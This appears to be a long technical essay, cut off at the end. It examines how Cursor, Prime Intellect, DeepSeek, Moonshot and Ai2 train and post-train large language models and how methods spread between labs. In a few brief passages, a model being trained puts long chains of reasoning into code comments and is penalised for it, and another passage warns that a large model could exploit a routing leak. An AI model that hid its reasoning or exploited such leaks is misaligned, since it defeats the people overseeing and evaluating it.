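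Cursor first continued K2.5's pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. It used passages of 32,000 tokens for most of this stage and then lengthened them to 256,000. It then briefly fine-tuned the model and trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. To test whether the extra pretraining would help, the team took three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, pretrained each for a different amount, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted Cursor's code after pretraining, the higher its reward after reinforcement learning.

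Robinson wrote in a post that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base (quoted in techbird365, 2026, *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi*). If he was counting operations and included K2's pretraining run of about 3.0 × 10²⁴, Cursor's own training took at least 9 × 10²⁴, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. This figure is rough, because he didn't explain how he counted and reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate answers. Still, it suggests that Cursor had enough compute to pretrain a model of V3's size and chose to use it for post-training and code.

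The size of the improvement depends on whose test of K2.5 one uses:

| Test | K2.5, tested by Cursor | K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in several programming languages, Composer 2 barely beats the score Moonshot reported for K2.5. Its largest gain, 25 points, was on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. Some of that gain must come from Cursor training the model in the same software it used for the test. But Cursor's customers also use that software, and the tasks look more like real work than those in most benchmarks. Half of them need changes to 181 or more lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines for the usual public tests. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored between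 Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at 58.2, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 63.9.

### Reinforcement learning on a trillion parameters

Cursor's engineers started from published methods. They removed both divisions that Liu and colleagues had criticised in GRPO. They also tried the first of DAPO's fixes, leaving overlong answers out of the update, but dropped it after small tests showed no benefit. Other problems appeared only because K2.5 is a very large mixture-of-experts model.

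One program generates the model's attempts at a task, and another uses those attempts to update the weights. The two programs round numbers slightly differently, which does little harm in an ordinary network. But in K2.5, when two experts have almost the same score, the rounding difference can change which one the router picks. The training program then calculates a token's probability with different experts from those that produced the token, and updates the model using the wrong probability. Cursor used a technique others had published, in which the generating program records its choices of expert and the training program reuses them. Cursor also added a check that rejects a recorded expert if its score in the training program is implausibly low.

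Even the method of division could ruin a training run. When Cursor used the fast, approximate division that GPUs offer to convert numbers to a 4-bit format, training broke down after about a hundred steps. The same shortcut was harmless with the 8-bit format Cursor used elsewhere.

Cursor also changed how it measured the model's drift from its reference copy. Let q be the probability that the model in training gives to a token it has just produced, p the probability from the reference copy, and r = p / q. Two formulas give the right answer on average:

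- k₁ = −log r
- k₃ = (r − 1) − log r

Much public software uses k₃ because it varies less when the two models nearly agree, but Cursor uses k₁. When the models disagree, one unlikely token can outweigh hundreds of others under k₃. For example, if the model produces a token with q = 0.001 and p = 0.5, then r is 500, k₁ is −6.2 and k₃ is 492.8.

The team also had to build environments to train the model in. Each attempt runs on its own virtual machine with a copy of a codebase, and one of Cursor's clusters can start more than 500 such machines a second. After every update, the engineers had to send the new weights to computers in the United States and Europe, but reinforcement learning changes the weights so little that the differences compress to a few gigabytes. Cursor also watches for unwanted behaviour and adds rewards or penalties when it notices any. At one point, for example, the model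 began writing long chains of reasoning into code comments.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* finds that both Composer's average score and its chance of solving a task at least once in several attempts rose during reinforcement learning. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce, but if that were all it did here, the second measure would have stayed flat. So Cursor probably did more than bring out what Moonshot had put into the weights, although the continued pretraining may have made this possible.

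### INTELLECT-3: the same base trained by two companies

Prime Intellect, the company behind PrimeRL, took the same route with a smaller model and published its training code, recipe and practice tasks. It fine-tuned the base version of Z.ai's 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, then trained it with reinforcement learning on up to 512 H200 GPUs (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*).

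Z.ai had already turned this base into an assistant, so anyone can compare two companies' post-training of the same pretrained weights. On LiveCodeBench, INTELLECT-3 scored 69.3%, 8% better than Z.ai's version. It scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and matched GLM-4.6, a newer Z.ai model more than three times its size, on competition mathematics. An outside team can therefore post-train a base better than its developer, at least in mathematics and programming.

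Published training code also doesn't settle every engineering choice, as Prime Intellect's experience shows. Its engineers tried expert parallelism and left it out because it slowed training down. Workshop Labs started from Prime Intellect's software but found that K2 needed expert parallelism. To handle longer texts, Prime Intellect tried splitting each text between GPUs, but this reduced accuracy with the experimental software then available. It moved intermediate results to ordinary memory instead, which raised the limit from 48,000 tokens to 72,000. Cursor relied on splitting texts, after working out how to do so efficiently with latent attention. All three teams made sensible choices, but an engineer who copied one team's settings to another's model would have lost speed or accuracy.

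The optimizer is a similar case. Citing earlier research, Senghaas and colleagues write that a model pretrained with Muon does best if post-training also uses Muon, and they adapted Muon to run across many machines. Moonshot had pretrained K2 with Muon, yet Cursor used AdamW to continue K2.5's pretraining and still got a strong model. Muon might have worked better, but only a second run could show whether it would. A builder who wants to match the optimizer has to learn from a report which one the original developer used.

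### What post-training leaves unpractised

Teams that build on weights someone else trained become good at reinforcement learning, designing tasks and rewards, and running very large models efficiently. They start with decisions that someone else has made. For example, Cursor could use the results of the scaling experiments, synthetic data and work on Muon that the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes, without repeating any of it.

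Cursor assembled a large code dataset, wrote its own low-precision training software and ran a small scaling experiment on Qwen, all of which would also help in a pretraining run. But its data only had to make a capable model better at programming. A team that starts from random weights must also decide how much prose, mathematics and foreign-language text to include, and it can't fully judge the mixture until it has used most of its compute. Some faults show up only after trillions of tokens, as NVIDIA found with Nemotron 3 Ultra. A team that starts from finished weights gets no practice diagnosing such faults or deciding when to return to an earlier checkpoint.

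### Is pretraining optional?

Cursor's results make a good case for building on weights someone else trained. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks explain that they worked from the top down, starting with further training on an open base. This put a useful model in front of customers quickly, and Cursor could then shape it around how those customers worked. They argue that a model has limited capacity, so one devoted to software engineering can be better at it and cheaper to run.

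Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, strengthens the argument because Cursor built it on the same K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2, and that its own training took 85% of the compute. The score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 73.7 to 79.8 in about two months. At $2.50 per million output tokens, Composer 2.5 cost a fraction of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* puts it third on an independent index of coding agents. A company in this position can let others pay for pretraining and compete on its knowledge of its users.

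The reply is that such a company depends on whoever releases the next base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out that Cursor wanted its own model because it was buying models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with them. Moonshot was a safer supplier because it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so Cursor could have gone on improving K2.5 for years. But Cursor could not make K2.5 larger or change the data behind its general knowledge, and Cursor's report says the base is probably smaller than the closed models it competes with.

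A better open base may also come with worse terms. According to an article on Interconnected, a blog about technology and China, the licence for Kimi K3 has a new clause that gives Moonshot a share of some users' revenue. The article also describes a political risk, since the US government has been debating ways to block or discourage American use of Chinese open-weight models. An American company that had built its main product on Kimi could lose access to the next version for reasons unrelated to engineering.

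Changing bases also takes work. Applied Compute, a company that has trained K3 with reinforcement learning, had to find new ways to save memory and to measure how much the outputs of its training and generating programs differed. It generates the model's attempts with 4-bit weights, which need two machines instead of the four that 16-bit weights would need. A company can reuse its reinforcement learning skills on a new base, but it has to redo much of the detailed engineering and all of the training runs.

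I think relying on someone else's weights matters least to a company that sells one specialised product and can accept being a few months behind. It seriously limits a company that wants to reach the frontier, and Cursor seems to have come to the same conclusion.

### Cursor's first model trained from scratch

In the post confirming the Kimi base, Robinson wrote that Cursor would do full pretraining in the future. A month later, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that the new model would be trained from scratch with 10 to 20 times as much compute as Cursor's earlier ones. 鲍's *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5*, based on reporting by The Information, says the companies trained it at Colossus, xAI's data centre.

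SpaceXAI released the model as Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Musk called it comparable to Anthropic's Opus models, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that it trailed rivals' largest models. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that it came fourth on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index. The companies could not use CursorBench to show an improvement over Composer, because the training data included Cursor's own codebase.

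This was a strong result for a first joint model, but it is poor evidence that Cursor had learned to pretrain by doing post-training. Cursor says it trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor. Musk emphasised xAI's role. Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium* (2026) recounts his announcement in May that xAI had finished training a 1.5-trillion-parameter model for coding. That was probably the same model. xAI had been pretraining Grok models for years and owned the data centre. Cursor brought experience of reinforcement learning on programming tasks and records of how programmers work with AI agents, which xAI could not have got from any open release. Neither company has said who chose the data mixture or who dealt with faults during the run.

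SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase on 14 August. Cursor (2026) explained the deal largely as a way to get more compute, through access to what it called the world's largest fleet of GPUs. Cursor thus ended its dependence on open bases by joining a company that already knew how to pretrain. The price reflected Cursor's customers and data as well as its models.

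Even that did not make it independent of its rivals. Many programmers had chosen Cursor because it let them use any company's models. By 1 December SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. Ehsan (2026) argues in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that a competitor's decision about access to its models could still determine whether the purchase pays off.

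## DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3: rival laboratories learning from each other's releases

DeepSeek and Moonshot clearly study what the other publishes. Unlike Cursor, which needed Moonshot's finished weights, they pretrain their own models and have little use for each other's weights.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in spring 2026 in two sizes, the large V4-Pro and the small V4-Flash. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights and a 47-page report late that month.

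| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active for each token | 49 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Experts chosen for each token | 6 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Longest text | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Training data | Outline only | Not released |

DeepSeek designed V4 to process long texts with less computation and memory. Some layers merge every four tokens into one cache entry and attend to only 1,024 of these entries for each new token. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the entries. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of the previous model's.

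Moonshot's K3 is much larger than K2 and sends each token to sixteen experts instead of eight. To limit the traffic between GPUs, K3 compresses each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it, so the sixteen experts receive as many numbers in total as the eight did in K2. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Moonshot chose these figures to keep that total the same.

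### What came with the weights

DeepSeek's report gives most of the settings a team would need to plan a similar run. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 94.4 million. The learning rate peaked at 0.0002 and ended at a tenth of that, and the length of the training texts increased in stages from 4,000 tokens to a million. By the usual estimate, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times as many as V3's pretraining. DeepSeek refers readers to its code for some details of the model's attention design.

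DeepSeek's disclosures still have gaps. V4-Flash used ordinary attention for its first trillion tokens before switching to a kind that needs less compute. V4-Pro used ordinary attention for longer, but DeepSeek doesn't say for how many tokens.

Moonshot released more software. *Kimi K3 — Research Notes*, an inventory posted on Hugging Face, lists six code repositories under permissive licences, while the weights have a stricter one. Three of them come from the training of K3 itself:

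- MoonEP moves tokens between GPUs and gives each GPU the same amount of work, however unevenly the router spreads the tokens (Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library* (2026)).
- FlashKDA runs K3's new attention layers quickly.
- AgentENV runs the isolated virtual machines in which the model practises agent tasks. Moonshot created 51.2 million of these during training and evaluation, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

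Neither company released its training data. DeepSeek says it extended V3's collection, removed machine-generated web pages, prioritized long documents such as scientific papers and, at a later stage, added records of agents at work. It doesn't name its sources or give proportions. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* listed K3's datasets as undisclosed at launch, and the repositories released afterward contain engineering tools rather than training data.

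A rival could therefore learn a good deal about how to run such a training job but very little about what data to use. Methods moved quickly between the companies, and three can be clearly traced through dates and citations.

### Muon's path from a blog post to DeepSeek-V4

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon, the optimizer Moonshot used for K2, in a 2024 blog post. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW treats each number in the matrix separately.

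Suppose the recent training signal for a small matrix has the rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). This signal is 100 times as strong in the direction (1, 1), where two inputs change together, as in the direction (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls. If the signal stays the same for a while, AdamW turns all four numbers into roughly 1, which leaves the weights unchanged in the weaker direction. Muon turns the rows into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which changes the weights equally in both directions. The model can then learn from weak but useful signals that a few dominant ones would otherwise hide.

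In general, any matrix can be written as U × Σ × Vᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of each direction, and Muon uses U × Vᵀ instead. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so the software repeatedly applies a formula that pushes every strength s towards 1. DeepSeek uses two formulas:

- for eight rounds: 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵
- for two more rounds: 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

The first formula enlarges small values quickly but leaves them between about 0.7 and 1.2. The second then moves them toward 1, so that 0.7 becomes 0.97 after one application and 1.00 after two.

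Jordan's version of Muon was not ready for large models. In February 2025, Moonshot published a report on Moonlight, a model it had trained to find out what changes Muon needed to work at scale. Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* names two, adding weight decay and adjusting the size of each update. Without that adjustment, the numbers in Muon's update for a large matrix are much smaller than those in AdamW's. For a matrix with 7,168 rows and fewer columns, the numbers would typically be about 1/√7,168, or 0.012. Moonshot scaled them to about 0.2, close to AdamW's usual size, so that a team could switch from AdamW to Muon and keep the same learning rates.

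That July, Moonshot released K2. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* emphasises that pretraining finished without a single sudden jump in the error. DeepSeek adopted Muon for most of V4's weights, with the same adjustment but a factor of 0.18, and cites both Jordan's post and the Moonlight report. V4-Pro's peak learning rate of 0.0002 is almost the same as the 0.00022 DeepSeek used for V3 with AdamW.

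DeepSeek added the second formula above to what it copied, and left out Moonshot's remedy for exploding attention scores because V4's attention allowed a simpler one.

Muon then changed again. The matrix that produces an attention layer's queries has a separate part for each head, and the original method processes all the parts together. Z.ai, for GLM-5 (February 2026), and Moonshot, for K3, processed each part separately so that heads with strong signals wouldn't dominate the others. DeepSeek did the same for its next model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the change beat ordinary Muon and cites GLM-5 and K3 as further evidence. It also cites earlier research on differences between heads, so DeepSeek may have had the idea independently. It is also unclear whether Moonshot got the idea from Z.ai.

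A model's files don't normally record which optimizer produced them, let alone the factor of 0.2. DeepSeek could learn both only from text, training code or people.

### From V3's fixed steps to K3's quantiles

Moonshot, in turn, adopted DeepSeek-V3's method for spreading work evenly across its experts. DeepSeek had introduced it in August 2024, in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. The method moves each expert's bias by a fixed 0.001 after every batch.

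Jianlin Su, a researcher at Moonshot, explained the method on his blog in March 2025 (Su, 2025, *MoE Tour*) and published a replacement on 22 February 2026. Su (2026, *MoE World Tour*) pointed out that the original method's step of 0.001 suits scores between 0 and 1 but needs retuning if a developer changes how the router calculates them. Some layers also stay unbalanced whatever happens, especially the first ones and those with very many experts.

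Su's method, quantile balancing, calculates the right correction directly. With m tokens in a batch and k of n experts for each token, every expert should receive mk/n tokens. If sᵢⱼ is the score that token i gives expert j, the software computes:

- for each token, a cutoff αᵢ: the (k + 1)-th highest of its scores after the current corrections
- for each expert, a new correction βⱼ: the (mk/n + 1)-th highest value of sᵢⱼ − αᵢ among all the tokens

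From the next batch on, the router subtracts βⱼ from the expert's scores. Suppose eight tokens each choose one of four experts, so the fair share is two tokens per expert. One expert has no correction yet, and its scores differ from the eight tokens' cutoffs by 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09, 0.04, −0.05, −0.12 and −0.20. It gets the five tokens with positive differences. Subtracting the third-highest difference, 0.15, leaves two tokens above their cutoffs. DeepSeek's rule would need about 150 batches to move that far. In practice, the other experts' corrections change at the same time, so the balance is only approximate. Su also found little advantage in layers that the old rule already handled well.

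He also warned that the software must choose experts with the old correction before it calculates the new one. Otherwise, the choice for one token would depend slightly on later tokens, which the model won't have when people use it. A large model could learn to exploit this leak, even if a small one might not benefit from it. Su thought that an earlier paper had made this mistake. Practitioners usually learn about such problems by running into them, but he explained this one publicly in a few paragraphs.

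Other people were using the method months before K3 came out in July. Chang (2026), in *Causal Routing Bias for Aux-Loss-Free MoE Training*, had tried it in small experiments by 17 March. At first it worked as claimed, but not as well as he wanted, and he thought bugs in his own code might be the reason. In April, Larry Dial published a test of it on a 32-billion-parameter model for the open project Marin.

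*Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the German company Aleph Alpha, recounts this sequence and adds a step. A large batch is spread over many GPUs, none of which has all the scores. Su and Dial averaged the results from different GPUs, and Moonshot sorted the scores into bins and added up the counts, so both got estimates. Aleph Alpha found an efficient way to get the exact answer. In its 7.5-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert's excess over its fair share fell from 92% with averaging to 74% with the exact method. The team ran each version only once and didn't test Moonshot's bins, so the size of the improvement over K3's method is unknown.

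K3's download includes the final corrections, which the model needs to run, but not the procedure that produced them. The idea spread through two blog posts and several papers, and it reached Marin before Moonshot had released any weights that used it.

DeepSeek has not adopted the replacement. V4 keeps the old rule and its step of 0.001, even though DeepSeek changed the scoring function, a change that Su had said would require retuning. V4 avoids the problem in the early layers by using a fixed formula to assign tokens to experts there. V4.1-Flash still uses biases, with separate sets for text and images.

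Techniques borrowed from different sources can also interfere with each other. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports such a conflict in a model that uses V3's routing. A company that took its balancing method from DeepSeek and its optimizer from Moonshot would have had to discover this for itself.

### Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention

Three quarters of K3's attention layers don't keep a growing cache. For each head, they keep a single table of 128 by 128 numbers, S, and update it with every new token. The table works as a memory in which a key k retrieves a value v. Researchers improved the update in several steps, which Chen and colleagues trace:

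| Method | What happens to the memory |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | Add v × kᵀ |
| DeltaNet | Subtract β × (S × k − v) × kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | As DeltaNet, after multiplying the whole memory by a factor α |
| Kimi Delta Attention | As Gated DeltaNet, with a separate α for each channel |

Suppose the memory returns 5 for some key of length 1, and a new token pairs the same key with 3. Linear attention adds the two, so the memory now returns 8. DeltaNet corrects the difference between the old value and the new one, so the memory returns 3 if β is 1. The factor α lets old information fade. At 0.9 per token, an entry keeps 35% of its strength after ten tokens, and at 0.999 it keeps 99%. In Kimi Delta Attention, some channels can forget quickly while others keep information for a long time.

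Academic researchers did much of the early work. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that Gated DeltaNet appeared in late 2024 and had reached frontier models by the middle of 2026. He used it in a hybrid version of OLMo, and Alibaba's latest Qwen models have a related design. Moonshot published its own variant in late 2025 with a 48-billion-parameter test model, Kimi Linear. Its experiments supported using three of the new layers for every layer of latent attention, the method Moonshot had taken from DeepSeek.

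For K3, Moonshot used almost exactly the same ratio in a model 58 times as large. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, from K3's configuration file, that 24 of 93 layers use latent attention, compared with 7 of 27 in Kimi Linear. Anyone who downloads the model can see the ratio, but the comparison that led Moonshot to choose it is in the earlier paper.

Moonshot also removed a slow step from its attention software. To process 16 tokens at once, the software divides by the product of their decay factors, which can be so close to zero that the result overflows. Kimi Linear had to use a slower procedure for some of this work. K3 keeps the natural logarithm of every decay factor at or above −5, so the result can't exceed e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴. The 16-bit format that the GPUs use can represent numbers up to 3.4 × 10³⁸, so K3 doesn't need the slower procedure. The next company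 to try this kind of attention can read about the limit in Moonshot's report and get the fast version from FlashKDA.

In all three cases, the method spread through papers, blog posts and code. As with V3, the weights helped mainly by providing evidence that the method worked in a very large model. DeepSeek could have read about Muon in 2024, but it adopted the optimizer only after Moonshot had trained K2 with it. That timing is consistent with DeepSeek waiting for proof at scale, though it may have been busy with its own experiments.

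### Anticipatory Routing, a fix without an explanation

Besides the clamping that gpt-oss also uses, DeepSeek found a second remedy, Anticipatory Routing, for the extreme values that kept making V4's training error jump. At training step t, the model processes a batch with its current weights but sends the tokens to the experts that its weights at an earlier step, t − Δt, would have chosen. To avoid keeping two sets of weights in memory, the software fetches each batch early, works out the routing at step t − Δt and saves the choices for step t. This makes training about 20% slower while it is on, so DeepSeek turns it on only after a jump, once the software has rewound training a short way, and turns it off again after a while. If it were on for 5% of the run, it would add about 1% to the total time.

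One plausible guess is that the delay interrupts a feedback loop. Without it, a change in the weights alters the routing at once, the new routing alters the next change in the weights, and extreme values can build up quickly. DeepSeek writes that the theory behind both remedies is not yet fully understood, and that it is sharing them so that others can explore them.

Another team can use Anticipatory Routing without that understanding. An experienced engineer could write the code from the short description, but DeepSeek doesn't give the length of the delay or say how long the method stays on. A good theory might predict both for a new model. Without one, each team has to find them by trial and error and can't know in advance whether its own jumps have the same cause.

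V3's load balancing spread in the same way. DeepSeek published it in August 2024, and Moonshot had used it in K2 by July 2025. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) gave a mathematical account of it only that December. Han and Zhong work at the University of Chicago's business school and had no part in inventing the method. Su lists their paper among related work in the post that introduced his replacement, so theory may help researchers improve on a method that was developed without it.

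### K3's 2.5-fold gain and the case for larger bases

Moonshot claims K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, meaning it gets the same improvement from about 40% of the compute. The two models are a year apart, so this is a little slower than the roughly threefold annual progress Aschenbrenner assumed in 2024.

A rival that copied K3's architecture would get only part of the gain, because Moonshot's figure also includes better training and data recipes. Chen and colleagues put the benefit of one architectural change, Attention Residuals, at 1.25 times. It lets each layer draw directly on the results of earlier groups of layers instead of receiving only their running total. If the gains multiply, the other changes together contributed a factor of 2, but outsiders can't tell how much of that came from data they have never seen.

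They can at least study what is in the weights. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), which develops a variant of the method, examines the 186 learned settings in K3's files that control these connections.

K3 still needed much more compute than K2. It uses more than three times as many parameters for each token, so even training it on K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as V4-Pro took.

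*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises the reason Moonshot's report gives for spending so much on pretraining. Most open developers had stayed at around a trillion parameters and concentrated on reinforcement learning and other post-training. Moonshot expects that as they all apply increasingly sophisticated post-training to bases of similar size, their models will become more and more alike, while the best closed models pull further ahead.

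Some evidence supports this. Post-training methods have become standard enough that DeepSeek says it used no new algorithms to post-train V4.1-Flash. Cursor got impressive results from a Kimi base and then decided it needed to pretrain. But V4.1-Flash also suggests that a better base doesn't have to be bigger. DeepSeek says the model's base version, trained on 45 trillion tokens, performs about as well as V4-Pro's with a third of the parameters. It credits both the new design and better training data. It also says that all the important changes in post-training were to the data, which suggests that rivals who know the algorithms still lack the most valuable part.

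Moonshot had an obvious interest in the argument because it was releasing the largest open model. Its prediction is also hard to distinguish from the simpler prediction that whoever uses more compute will get ahead.

### How far behind the closed models

DeepSeek estimated from reasoning tests that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months. V4-Pro did better than GPT-5.2 on those tests and slightly worse than GPT-5.4. In July, after K3, Lambert put the gap between open and closed models at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. Epoch AI estimated the gap more systematically and got similar figures of four months in general and six to seven in cyber capabilities.

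The distance depends heavily on the test. Moonshot published these scores with K3:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a terminal) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| FrontierSWE (difficult software projects) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
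| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, rating) | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 |

Moonshot itself judged K3 weaker overall than both closed models and noticeably less pleasant to use, although the first row alone suggests no gap. The models also ran in different agent software, and some of Fable 5's results include answers from an older Claude model that took over when Fable declined a request. Open models also differ from one another in ways that averages don't show. K3 came third overall on Artificial Analysis's general index, and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* notes that no other open model was close. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash matches closed models on most standard agent tests but falls behind on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

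Because the closed models kept improving, a roughly constant gap of a few months means the followers must have improved about as fast. They could not have done this by mastering one old method and repeating it.

It still doesn't show where the improvement came from, or how large the gap would be if DeepSeek and Moonshot had kept their reports secret. The measurements also cover only released models, so if a closed company has a much stronger model in house, its lead in methods is larger than the benchmarks suggest.

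OpenAI and Anthropic can read about quantile balancing as easily as DeepSeek can, and they have more compute to use it with. A published method narrows the gap between the open laboratories and these leaders only if the leaders already had something as good or choose not to use it. Publication probably does more to keep the open laboratories level with one another than to narrow that gap. The citations are better evidence of this than any benchmark, because they show where a particular technique came from.

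### Compute as the tighter limit

Chips now seem scarcer than knowledge for laboratories as capable as these two. When Lambert visited Moonshot, he joked that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand top GPUs, and the staff were shocked. After K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the capacity to serve them. Lambert adds that Chinese companies had fewer users until recently, which left a larger share of their chips for training.

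A shortage of compute also limits what a laboratory can learn from others. Dial's test of quantile balancing took about 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of V4-Pro's pretraining. Anyone can read Su's post, but a company has to run tests like Dial's on every method it considers, including those it rejects.

A new US rule may make the shortage worse. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more,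 if it loses this access entirely.

In that case Moonshot would still need twice as long, even though it would keep its staff, its code and every paper its rivals had published. If the forecast is right, compute determines how fast Moonshot can move. But the forecast comes from unnamed sources and describes a complete loss of access, which may not happen.

Better methods can make up for some missing chips. A gain like K3's would more than offset a halving of Moonshot's compute, but only once, and American companies make such gains too. A company that had never trained a large model would benefit much less from access to overseas chips, because it would first have to learn what DeepSeek and Moonshot already know. The reports may well help such a company more than extra GPUs would.

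### The industry letter's shared foundation of knowledge

On 24 July 2026, shortly before K3's weights were due to be released, a group of American technology companies published an open letter against early restrictions on open models. The version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 200 signatories, including NVIDIA, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Lambert's Interconnects. The letter says that open-source software created "a shared foundation of knowledge" for generations of engineers, and describes open-weight models as an important part of a similar foundation for AI.

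The comparison with open-source software fits some releases better than others. Nobody can rebuild a model from its weights the way a programmer can rebuild a program from its source code. Most of the benefits the letter lists, such as start-ups and universities building on advanced models "without training one from scratch", come from running or adapting a finished model.

DeepSeek and Moonshot built a shared foundation of knowledge, and Z.ai, Aleph Alpha and Marin drew on it or added to it. This knowledge spread mainly through reports, blog posts and code, and less through weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss but published hardly anything about how it was trained, yet the letter would count it as an open-weight model, just like K3. A law that protected only the release of weights would leave developers free to stop publishing everything else.

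The signatories also ask the government to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks for training, which suggests that open-weight releases don't usually include them.

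## OLMo 3, K2-Horizon and Puro-2B: releases that include the recipe

A few developers already publish the kind of datasets and training tools that the letter's signatories want the government to fund. None of the models described here is as capable as Kimi K3, but their releases show how much other developers hold back. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers can measure and compare models reliably with the weights alone, but sometimes need the data or training code to explain why a model behaves as it does. A team planning a successor needs such explanations to know which choices made the earlier model good.

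### OLMo 3, part by part

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, released OLMo 3 in late 2025 in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list what the team published for every stage of training. Each part lets outsiders answer a question that the final weights can't settle:

| Published part | Question it lets outsiders answer |
|---|---|
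| Training mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens | Had the model already seen a test question? |
| The 9-trillion-token pool behind the mixture | Would a different selection of text have worked better? |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When did the model learn to solve mathematics problems? |
| Data for each post-training stage | Which examples taught the model a particular habit? |
| Training code | How much does one change help if everything else stays the same? |
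| Training logs | When did the error jump, and how fast did it recover? |

The first question was at the centre of the dispute over random rewards. Researchers could only test whether Qwen2.5 had memorised the problems, whereas they can search OLMo 3's training data. Ai2 also released a set of reinforcement learning questions after removing any that overlapped with the earlier training data. If a model improves on those questions, memorised answers are unlikely to be the reason.

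Checkpoints are more useful when outsiders know what text the model had been trained on by each one. For the first OLMo, Ai2 released more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps. *OLMo* (2024) also lists tools for looking up the text used at each step.

The finished 32-billion-parameter model does well against open-weight models of its size. After extra reinforcement learning, it scored 78.1 on AIME 2025, against 70.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, although it had trained on about a sixth as many tokens. It scored lower than Qwen3-32B on MMLU (86.4 against 88.8) and GPQA (57.5 against 67.3).

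### What came with K2-Horizon

The Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, released six K2-Horizon models on 3 September 2026. They belong to a different family from Moonshot's Kimi K2. The institute's founder, Eric Xing, wanted to show that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive", according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

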